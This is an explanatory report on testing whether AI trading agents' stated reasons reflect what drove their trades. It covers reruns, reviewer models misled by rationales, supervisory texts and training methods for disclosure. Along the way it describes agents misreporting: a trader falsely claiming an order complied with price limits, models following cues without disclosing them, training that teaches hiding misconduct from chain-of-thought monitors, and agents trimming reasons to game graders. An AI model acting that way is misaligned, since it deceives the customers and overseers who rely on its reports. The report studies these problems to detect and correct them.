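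Newer models appear more consistent. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases. About 95 percent of Terra's runs and 94 percent of Sonnet's gave the most common decision for their case. This measure is more lenient than counting only the cases where all three runs agree, because it gives partial credit when two of the three match. The figures imply that all three runs agreed in at least 85 percent of cases for Terra and 83 percent for Sonnet.

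Suppose an auditor reruns the purchase from the worked example once to check whether the firm kept all the inputs. The agent buys 90 percent of the time with the full folder, but would buy 30 percent of the time if the firm had lost the analyst's rating. At these rates, a single rerun is weak evidence of whether the folder is complete.

- If the rerun buys, that result is three times as likely with a complete folder as with an incomplete one (0.90 / 0.30).
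- If the rerun doesn't buy, that result is seven times as likely with an incomplete folder (0.70 / 0.10), but it still happens one time in ten when nothing is missing.

Ten reruns would usually settle the question. The agent would buy in at least seven of the ten reruns about 99 percent of the time with the complete folder, compared with about 1 percent of the time without the rating.

Khatchadourian argues that a regulator who samples past decisions will expect every one of them to reproduce. An agent whose decisions vary can fail that test even if its records are perfect. If each of 20 decisions has a 95 percent chance of matching when rerun once, all 20 will match only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). Rerunning each decision many times and measuring how often it recurs would be more informative.

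An agent can also be easy to reproduce because it barely responds to its inputs. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated its decision in every rerun of each of 50 proposed trades, but it chose "modify" for 82 percent of them and was right only 20 percent of the time. Removing an input from such an agent's folder might never change its answer.

A matching decision doesn't confirm the stated reason either. In the July tests, only 45 to 52 percent of runs followed the most common sequence of tool calls for their case, with the same inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs, and each time referred a data error to a person. In two of the runs, its search of past fixes found an entry covering 50 earlier cases that had also ended in a referral. In the other, it searched for a slightly different phrase and found nothing. A rationale citing those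 50 cases could be faithful only in the two runs that found the entry.

### When the reviewer reads the rationale

Software can check many trading rules directly from the records. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which a program checks each order against fixed rules and blocks those that break them. In one session under rules modelled on China's, a share's price could move no more than 10 percent in a day. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4 percent to $118.10, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. The highest permitted price was $112.53, so the program blocked the order.

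The claim of compliance was false, but the agent's stated reason for selling, to take profits, may still have been faithful. The program can detect the false claim but can't test whether the agent really sold for that reason.

Luo and colleagues then had four other models review 256 of DeepSeek's orders, half of which the program had blocked. The reviewers saw the rules, the account, the market prices and the order. In some conditions they also saw the trader's rationale, either alone or with an instruction to check specific items such as cash and holdings. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted a blocked order.

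| Reviewing model | Records only | With the rationale | With the rationale and an instruction to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 6.25% | 14.84% | 1.56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

The rationale raised Claude Fable's errors from 8 to 19 of the 128 blocked orders, even though every prompt told the reviewer not to treat the rationale as authoritative. With the instruction to check, the errors fell to 2. Claude Fable never rejected a valid order in these conditions, so the instruction did not simply make it refuse more often. For the other three models, the changes were small enough to be chance.

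None of the models wrongly accepted an order that broke the price limit or the ban on reselling shares the same day. Their errors all involved cash, holdings or borrowing limits, which accounted for 64 of the blocked orders, or half. Claude Fable accepted 30 percent of those 64 orders when it saw the rationale.

The experiment can't show why the rationale misled Claude Fable. Luo and colleagues added the trader's reasoning and its claim of compliance together, so either could be responsible. The prompt's extra length could also be responsible, because they did not test neutral text of the same length. They never gave the instruction to check without the rationale, so it may have made Claude Fable more sceptical of the trader or just better at the arithmetic. Adding the instruction to the records alone would help distinguish these two explanations.

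A rationale had an even larger effect on a reviewer in one of Khatchadourian's banking tests. A banking agent wanted to give a customer access to a referral offer that had expired. One reviewing model approved this in 18 of 20 runs when it saw the agent's rationale, and in 1 of 20 when it didn't. A second reviewing model blocked it in every run. Khatchadourian chose this single task for closer study, and removing the rationale also shortened the prompt.

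Running the same reviewer again may not expose its mistakes. On invented banking requests with known answers, the more easily swayed model almost always gave the same verdict each time. Yet it approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked required evidence and blocked 40 of 107 that it should have allowed.

Reviewing models can also rely on cues unrelated to the trades. Luo and colleagues asked their four models to spot market manipulation in trading records, first with account names that hinted at each trader's role and then with neutral names. The neutral names lowered the models' F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points out of 100. The best language model then scored 71, while a simple statistical classifier trained on 900 labelled examples scored 89.

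These results support using ordinary software to check whatever rules it can, and having a reviewer reach a verdict from the records before reading the rationale. The reviewer can then check each statement in the rationale. This would catch invented figures and false claims of compliance, but it wouldn't reveal a factor that drove the trade and was left out of the rationale.

### Why a well-graded rationale can be unfaithful

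Some studies have a model grade the rationale itself. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed five models for about 30 days as they traded with simulated money at live prices. For agents with a large set of tools, another model graded "evidence faithfulness", meaning how well the agent grounded its reasoning in what its tools returned. For agents given trading rules, it graded whether they identified the relevant rules and correctly handled conflicts between them. A program separately checked whether their trades obeyed the rules.

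Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, graded four qualities in agents that debated how to invest a portfolio: logic, evidence, consideration of alternatives, and "causal alignment". Causal alignment concerns how agents reason about causes in the market. The judge marks down an agent that, for example, treats a correlation between interest rates and share prices as proof that one drives the other. This doesn't measure faithfulness, because it doesn't test what caused the agent's own decision.

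These grades, like the earlier ratings of forecasters' reasoning, can't show what drove a decision. In the worked example, the rationale that cited earnings could score well because the earnings figure was in the folder and supported the purchase. "I bought because an analyst rated the shares a buy" would be more faithful, but a judge might mark it down for thin evidence.

Grades can also rise because agents are told the grading criteria. Huang and colleagues raised the average score from about 0.72 to 0.84 by giving agents more detailed instructions. Those instructions included the judge's standards for causal reasoning, so part of the improvement may just reflect agents following them.

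Across 210 runs, reasoning-quality scores had a correlation of 0.03 with return and 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that the rationales were unfaithful, since an agent can accurately report its reason for a trade that loses money.

Model judges are still useful for finding contradictions, unsupported figures and claims that no tool result backs up.

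### What supervisors require

As of late 2026, the main supervisory texts state that firms should control, test and document trading systems, but don't specify how to test an agent's explanation of its own decisions.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which sets out how banks should validate and monitor their models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them under its general risk management. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

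The EU markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing in February for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. It covers controls on orders before they reach the market, governance, testing, outsourcing and AI. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* adds that firms are fully responsible under the briefing for algorithms they get from others, and that its expectations on governance and explainability apply to AI.

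Most of the tests in law firms' summaries of the briefing check whether a system is safe to run. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* mentions tests of whether systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that firms must retest an algorithm after any change that could alter its behaviour, and must timestamp, approve and record the change. An update to an agent's language model would seem to count as such a change, and a record of it would help a reviewer choose the right version for a rerun.

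FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, addressed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. According to the survey, FINRA warns that agents may act beyond what the user authorized or intended, and expects firms to test and monitor them and keep people involved. The survey also examined texts from the UK, Canada and international bodies, and found none that prescribes a record format for agents or a method for examiners to test an agent's account of its own decisions.

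Record-keeping rules don't fill this gap. According to the survey, US brokerages that store records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or be able to recreate anything altered or deleted. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Neither rule makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning as records.

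A firm could keep every order and still lack the inputs it would need to test an agent's stated reason for a trade. To run that test later, it should save the prompts and the agent's memory as they were at the time of each trade, record the exact model version, and keep access to that version.

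## Training agents to report what drove the decision

Rerunning an agent with edited inputs can show what influenced a trade, but it takes hundreds of runs per factor, so no firm will do it for every order. If developers could train agents to report accurately what drove their trades, they would need these tests only for training and spot checks. The usual ways of training trading agents don't teach accurate reporting.

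### Why profit does not reward true reasons

Developers now tune models directly on trading rewards, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples several answers to the same input and compares them:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

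Training makes the text of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the agent in the worked example makes four attempts, buying in two and holding in two. The price rises, so each purchase earns a reward of 1 and each hold earns 0. The agent cites the analyst's rating for one purchase and the earnings for the other. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each purchase has an advantage of 1. If the rating drove both purchases, training reinforces the false rationale as strongly as the true one. The same happens if the reward is for forecast accuracy instead of profit.

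Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, added rewards for the text itself. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write an investment thesis and then choose one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. The model earned rewards first for organizing the thesis as a professional would, then for backing its claims with quotations and sources, and finally for choosing the correct rating. The researchers calculated the correct rating from the stock's returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for its volatility. None of these rewards depends on whether the thesis names what drove the rating.

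The model learned to imitate theses that were post-hoc rationalizations. Companies often hide their commercial models' reasoning, so the researchers gave market data to models such as o4-mini and collected only the final recommendation. A second model inferred steps that could have led to it, a third described how each kind of data contributed, and a program joined the pieces. Xiao and colleagues say this reconstructs the hidden reasoning, but they couldn't compare the result with the reasoning o4-mini had used. In the last stage, the model also learned from its own theses that had predicted the right direction, so a thesis that had nothing to do with the trade could stay in the training data because the trade was lucky.

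The researchers acknowledge a "thesis-to-decision gap", because a strong company can be a poor short-term trade. A model rewarded for short-term returns might learn to follow recent prices while writing about the company's finances. The backtest measured only returns, risk and how often predictions were right, so it can't show whether this happened.

### Disclosure after training on correct answers

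Rewarding correct answers can still improve a model's reasoning. If a problem is too hard to answer immediately, useful written steps make a correct answer more likely, so training reinforces them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 experiments on whether models disclose the hints they use, training on outcomes made reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off before the models disclosed every hint. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that such training can make models rely more on hints without a matching rise in how often they disclose them.

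Newer studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning helps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) credits it with making models depend on their written steps. On a measure of how necessary each step was to the answer, o4-mini scored 88 percent on school mathematics problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54 percent. But the study assigned at least one model, Grok-4, to a training category based on its behavior, so the comparison is partly circular. *RFEval* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, because a correct answer earns the reward even when the steps are incoherent.

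Developers can reward the reasoning directly. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), training with outcome rewards raised accuracy without reliably making the answer depend more on the reasoning. Adding a reward for that dependence helped, as did first training the model on a small set of expert solutions. *FaithRL* (2026) increased the share of faithful steps by rewarding steps individually, but it checked them against reference solutions, which don't exist for trades.

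An agent's stated reasoning can affect a trade and still omit something that influenced it. For example, an analyst's rating can lead the agent to write more optimistically about earnings without mentioning the rating. To train agents to disclose such influences, developers need examples in which they know what influenced the answer.

### Ignoring a cue or admitting it

Developers can train a model to ignore a misleading cue or to report following it. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

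Chua and colleagues introduced the first method, consistency training, in 2024. The developer collects a model's reasoning on a plain question, adds a cue that points to a wrong answer, and trains the model to give its original reasoning anyway. When Turpin and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers swayed by cues it had not been trained on fell from 10 to 2.5 percent.

For the second method, the researchers asked the model each question with and without a cue. When the cue changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the model's original reasoning to give the cue as the reason for the new answer. The model then learned to imitate the edited text. The researchers used two cues for training and saved five others for testing.

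They then stress-tested both methods by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for following cues to wrong answers, much as a flawed measure of profit might reward an agent for following a bad signal. All versions of the model learned to follow the cues almost every time, but they differed greatly in how often they reported doing so. The table shows results for the five cues saved for testing.

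| Training before the stress test | Disclosed the cue before the test, when swayed | Disclosed the cue after the test, when swayed | Followed a cue without disclosing it after the test, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignore the cue | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Admit the cue | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The stress test rewarded models for following cues but not for disclosing them. Disclosure probably rose in the model trained to admit cues because it already mentioned them fairly often, and because reasoning that a cue points to C reliably leads to answering C. Consistency training worked only until the model was rewarded for following cues, after which it followed them and almost never mentioned them.

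The 94 percent overstates how well the model recognized what had influenced it. By the end of the test, it followed every cue, so a model that had learned to always blame the cue would have scored 100 percent. The researchers also averaged how often the model admitted a real influence and how often it correctly reported no influence. Guessing would score 50 percent on this measure. The model scored 68 percent before the stress test and peaked at 77 percent during it, but fell to 57 percent as it began mentioning cues almost every time. Its admissions also became less informative. It often said only that a hint pointed to C, without making clear whether it would have chosen C anyway.

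For a trading agent, the choice between the methods depends on whether the factor should influence the trade. Apart from taxes, the price a customer paid for a share is rarely a good reason to sell it, so a developer could train the agent to make the same trade whatever that price was. An analyst's rating can be a legitimate reason to buy, so it makes more sense to train the agent to disclose the rating's influence.

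### A separate report rewarded for honesty

A model may hide a fault in its answer because admitting it would lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method meant to avoid this. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate judge scores this "confession" only for honesty and completeness, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure in about a quarter of training.

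OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As worded, that percentage is out of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

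In another experiment, a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate until it admitted nearly all its violations. Admitting a trick apparently earned the confession reward more easily than inventing a defence.

That may not hold for the causes of a trade. A judge can count words to check whether the model followed a length limit, but it can't detect an analyst's influence by reading the agent's answer. An agent can easily write "I bought because earnings were strong", and that reason fits the evidence in the folder. Confessions also concern broken instructions, and relying on the rating may not break any. The method better suits an agent that traded on a confidential tip against its instructions. To use it for ordinary causes, a developer would have to ask about each factor and score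 the answers against reruns.

### Better-supported reasons, and fewer of them

In *Loyal Agents*, the reward combines a correct decision with evidence for the stated reasons:

reward = −1 + 1.5 × D + 0.5 × F

D is 1 for the correct decision and 0 otherwise. F is the average score, from 0 to 1, that another model gives for how well the cited evidence supports the stated reasons. A correct decision earns 1 if its reasons are fully supported and 0.5 if none are supported.

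Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct decisions from about 59 to 71 percent and its average support from about 71 to 99 percent. Part of the gain in support came from giving fewer reasons. The three models in the study averaged 3.35 to 3.70 reasons per answer before training and 2.33 to 2.85 after. According to the paper, the models had partly learned to leave out weakly supported claims instead of finding better evidence.

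The reward encourages this because F is an average. Suppose an agent gives four reasons with support of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is 0.75, so a correct decision earns 0.875. If the agent deletes the two weaker reasons, F and the reward both rise to 1. If one of the deleted reasons had driven the decision, the rationale would be better supported but less faithful.

In one case, a user wanted renters insurance and set four requirements, for the premium, the policy length, the belongings insured and the deductible. A trained agent correctly recommended a policy but gave only one reason, that it cost $38 a month. The source supports that reason, but the other three requirements may also have influenced the decision. The researchers didn't test this by changing the policy's terms.

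In a sample of 100 answers from another trained model, 19 had well-supported reasons but the wrong choice.

### Models with known decision weights

No one knows in advance how much an analyst's rating should influence a particular agent. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing preferences themselves, giving them to models, and then asking the models to report them.

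The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one type of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condos. The options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher total:

score of an option = Σ (weight of an attribute × the option's value on that attribute)

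Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two condos that differ only in floor area, which has a weight of 60, and ceiling height, which has a weight of −80. The larger condo has higher ceilings, with values of 0.9 and 0.8, so it scores 54 − 64 = −10. The smaller one has values of 0.5 and 0.2 and scores 30 − 16 = 14, so Macbeth picks it. Few people would guess that a buyer dislikes high ceilings, so a model can't report this preference correctly just by describing a typical buyer.

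GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were trained on 5,000 choices, 50 from each of 100 decision-makers. The training text did not include the weights behind those choices. The researchers then gave the models 50 new choices per decision-maker and estimated from the answers which weights each model was using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the intended weights.

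In separate conversations, where the models had no access to their earlier choices, Plunkett and colleagues asked each model to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily it weighed each attribute. They averaged ten reports per decision-maker and compared the averages with the weights the models were using.

The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. In the last experiment, they tested preferences they had not instilled in the models, such as which cereal a model thought Jean Valjean would choose. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

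| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that the models had learned something about their new preferences that they could not have got from general knowledge. Training on only 50 correct reports then made their reports considerably more accurate for decision-makers whose weights they had never seen in a report. For comparison, the best correlation the researchers found in studies of people was about 0.80.

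The last two rows matter most for trading, because an agent's real preferences come from ordinary training. These rows are also harder to interpret, because a model's choice of cereal and its report may both reflect common beliefs about what people like. An accurate report therefore doesn't require self-knowledge. Having a different model guess the same weights would show how much of the 0.70 comes from shared beliefs.

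Plunkett and colleagues also caution that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The models may instead have learned to describe a preference while learning it from examples. An accurate report is useful to a customer either way, but the mechanism affects how far the skill is likely to generalize.

With a correlation of 0.75, the reported weights account for only 56 percent of the variation in the estimated weights (0.75²), although some of the mismatch comes from estimating each set of weights from only 50 choices. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size could still have a correlation of 1.

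The task was easier than explaining a trade for two other reasons. The researchers told the models which five attributes to consider, so the models didn't have to notice any other influences. The weights also describe a general preference rather than the cause of a single decision. For example, a large weight on ceiling height makes no difference when both condos have the same ceiling height. An agent could know that it usually trusts analysts' ratings and still not know whether it would have bought particular shares without the rating.

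### Training a copy to explain the original

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a model on an input, removed part of the input, such as a hint pointing to answer B, and ran the model again. They then trained an "explainer" model to predict whether the removal would change the original model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. The explainer was often a copy of the original model, which itself stayed unchanged.

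Li and colleagues report that a model generally learned to explain its own computations better than a different model did, even when the other was more capable. Their most detailed evidence comes from a different task, describing what activates particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen3 8B and 74 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the copy's advantage probably came from sharing the original's internal format. The 70B model scored only 64 until the researchers gave it a translation layer they had already trained to match the two formats. Mismatched formats aren't a problem when the explainer only has to read text and predict the effect of removing some of it.

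For trading, using a copy has a practical benefit. Training the copy can't change the trades, because the original model still makes them.

### A proposed training loop for a trading agent

These methods could fit together as follows. This is a proposal, and none of the studies above tested the combination.

1. The firm finishes training its trading model, freezes it, and saves the complete inputs for a varied set of decisions. If it wants the agent to ignore a factor such as the purchase price, it uses consistency training before this point.
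2. It makes a copy of the model to write reports. The copy first practises on fictional investors with known weights, such as one who gives analysts' ratings a weight of 70 and recent price rises a weight of −30.
3. The firm selects factors at random from the saved decisions and reruns the frozen model many times with and without each one.
4. The copy reads the inputs and the order, then reports a number for every factor. Its reward depends only on how close those numbers are to the measured influences, using the scoring rule described earlier.
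5. A program turns the report into a rationale that names every factor above a fixed influence, such as 0.1.
6. The firm tests the reports on companies, periods and kinds of factor that it left out of training. It repeats the process whenever the trading model changes.

Measuring one factor in each of 1,000 decisions, with 20 runs in each of two conditions, would take 40,000 runs, or $4,000 at the ten cents per run assumed earlier. It isn't clear whether 1,000 examples would be enough. Plunkett and colleagues got good results from 50 correct reports, while Li and colleagues used tens of thousands of examples.

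### How the loop could fail

The copy could learn from noisy measurements to report influences that don't exist. Suppose the firm saves money by running each decision only once with a factor and once without it, and calls the factor a driver if the agent buys only in the first run. In the worked example, the agent buys 90 percent of the time with the rating and 30 percent without it, so this test would correctly label the rating a driver 63 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.70). Removing an irrelevant factor would leave the buy rate at 90 percent, but the test would still label that factor a driver 9 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.10). If the folder contained the rating and nine irrelevant factors, each decision would produce an average of 0.81 false labels and 0.63 true ones, so most of the admissions the copy learned from would be false.

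With 20 runs in each condition and a cutoff of 0.3, the test would detect the rating about 99 percent of the time and mislabel an irrelevant factor less than 1 percent of the time. Rewarding the copy for numbers instead of yes-or-no labels also helps, because random measurement errors tend to cancel out over many decisions.

Vague reports are harder to prevent. Requiring a number for every factor stops the copy from leaving reasons out, as the models in *Loyal Agents* did, but it can still hedge. Suppose the rating has an influence of 0.60 in one decision out of five and none in the others. The average is 0.12. If the copy reports 0.12 every time, its average squared error is:

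0.2 × (0.12 − 0.60)² + 0.8 × (0.12 − 0)² ≈ 0.058

That is lower than the 0.072 the copy would get by always reporting zero, but the report never shows which purchases depended on the rating. With a cutoff of 0.1, the customer would see the rating named in every rationale. The firm should therefore compare the copy's error with the error from always reporting each factor's average. If the copy does no better, it has learned how the agent usually trades but can't explain individual trades.

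The agent could also change its decisions to make them easier to report. If the firm used one model for both jobs and let the reporting reward affect its trades, the model could earn a perfect score by always holding and reporting that nothing influenced it. It could also follow the analyst every time, which is easy to explain but may be bad for the customer. OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate, but the same model gives both the answer and the confession, so training one could still affect the other. Freezing the trading model avoids this, but the firm must then retrain the reporting copy after every update.

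The firm might undo this separation by acting on the reports. If it penalized the trading model whenever a report mentioned the purchase price, and the same model wrote the reports, the model could learn to leave the price out. Turpin and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can similarly teach the model to hide misconduct. It is safer to penalize the measured influence of the purchase price, regardless of what is in the report.

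Transfer to new markets is the least certain part. In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the model disclosed 94 percent of influences from cues that the stress test had rewarded but that the model had not been trained to disclose. The figure was 74 percent for three cues that the stress test had not rewarded, even though all the cues were fairly similar. Plunkett and colleagues tested new decision-makers but only one kind of decision. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which trained models, including the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, were poor at putting their reasoning into words.

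The influences on an agent's trades can also change with the market. The training data for *Trading-R1* came mostly from large companies during the rising market of 2024 and 2025. A copy trained on similar data might learn that ratings matter a little and falling prices hardly matter. In a crash, the agent could start selling because prices were falling while the copy kept reporting the old pattern. Random tests of recent trades would reveal this, but only after some customers had read the wrong reasons.

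Like any test that edits the inputs, the loop can't measure what the trading model learned about a real company in training. The firm could instead train one test version of the model on invented news that a fictional company's shares had doubled, and train a second version without that news. If both versions were given the same folder and only the first bought the shares, the invented news probably drove the purchase, and the firm could check whether a copy of the first version reported it.
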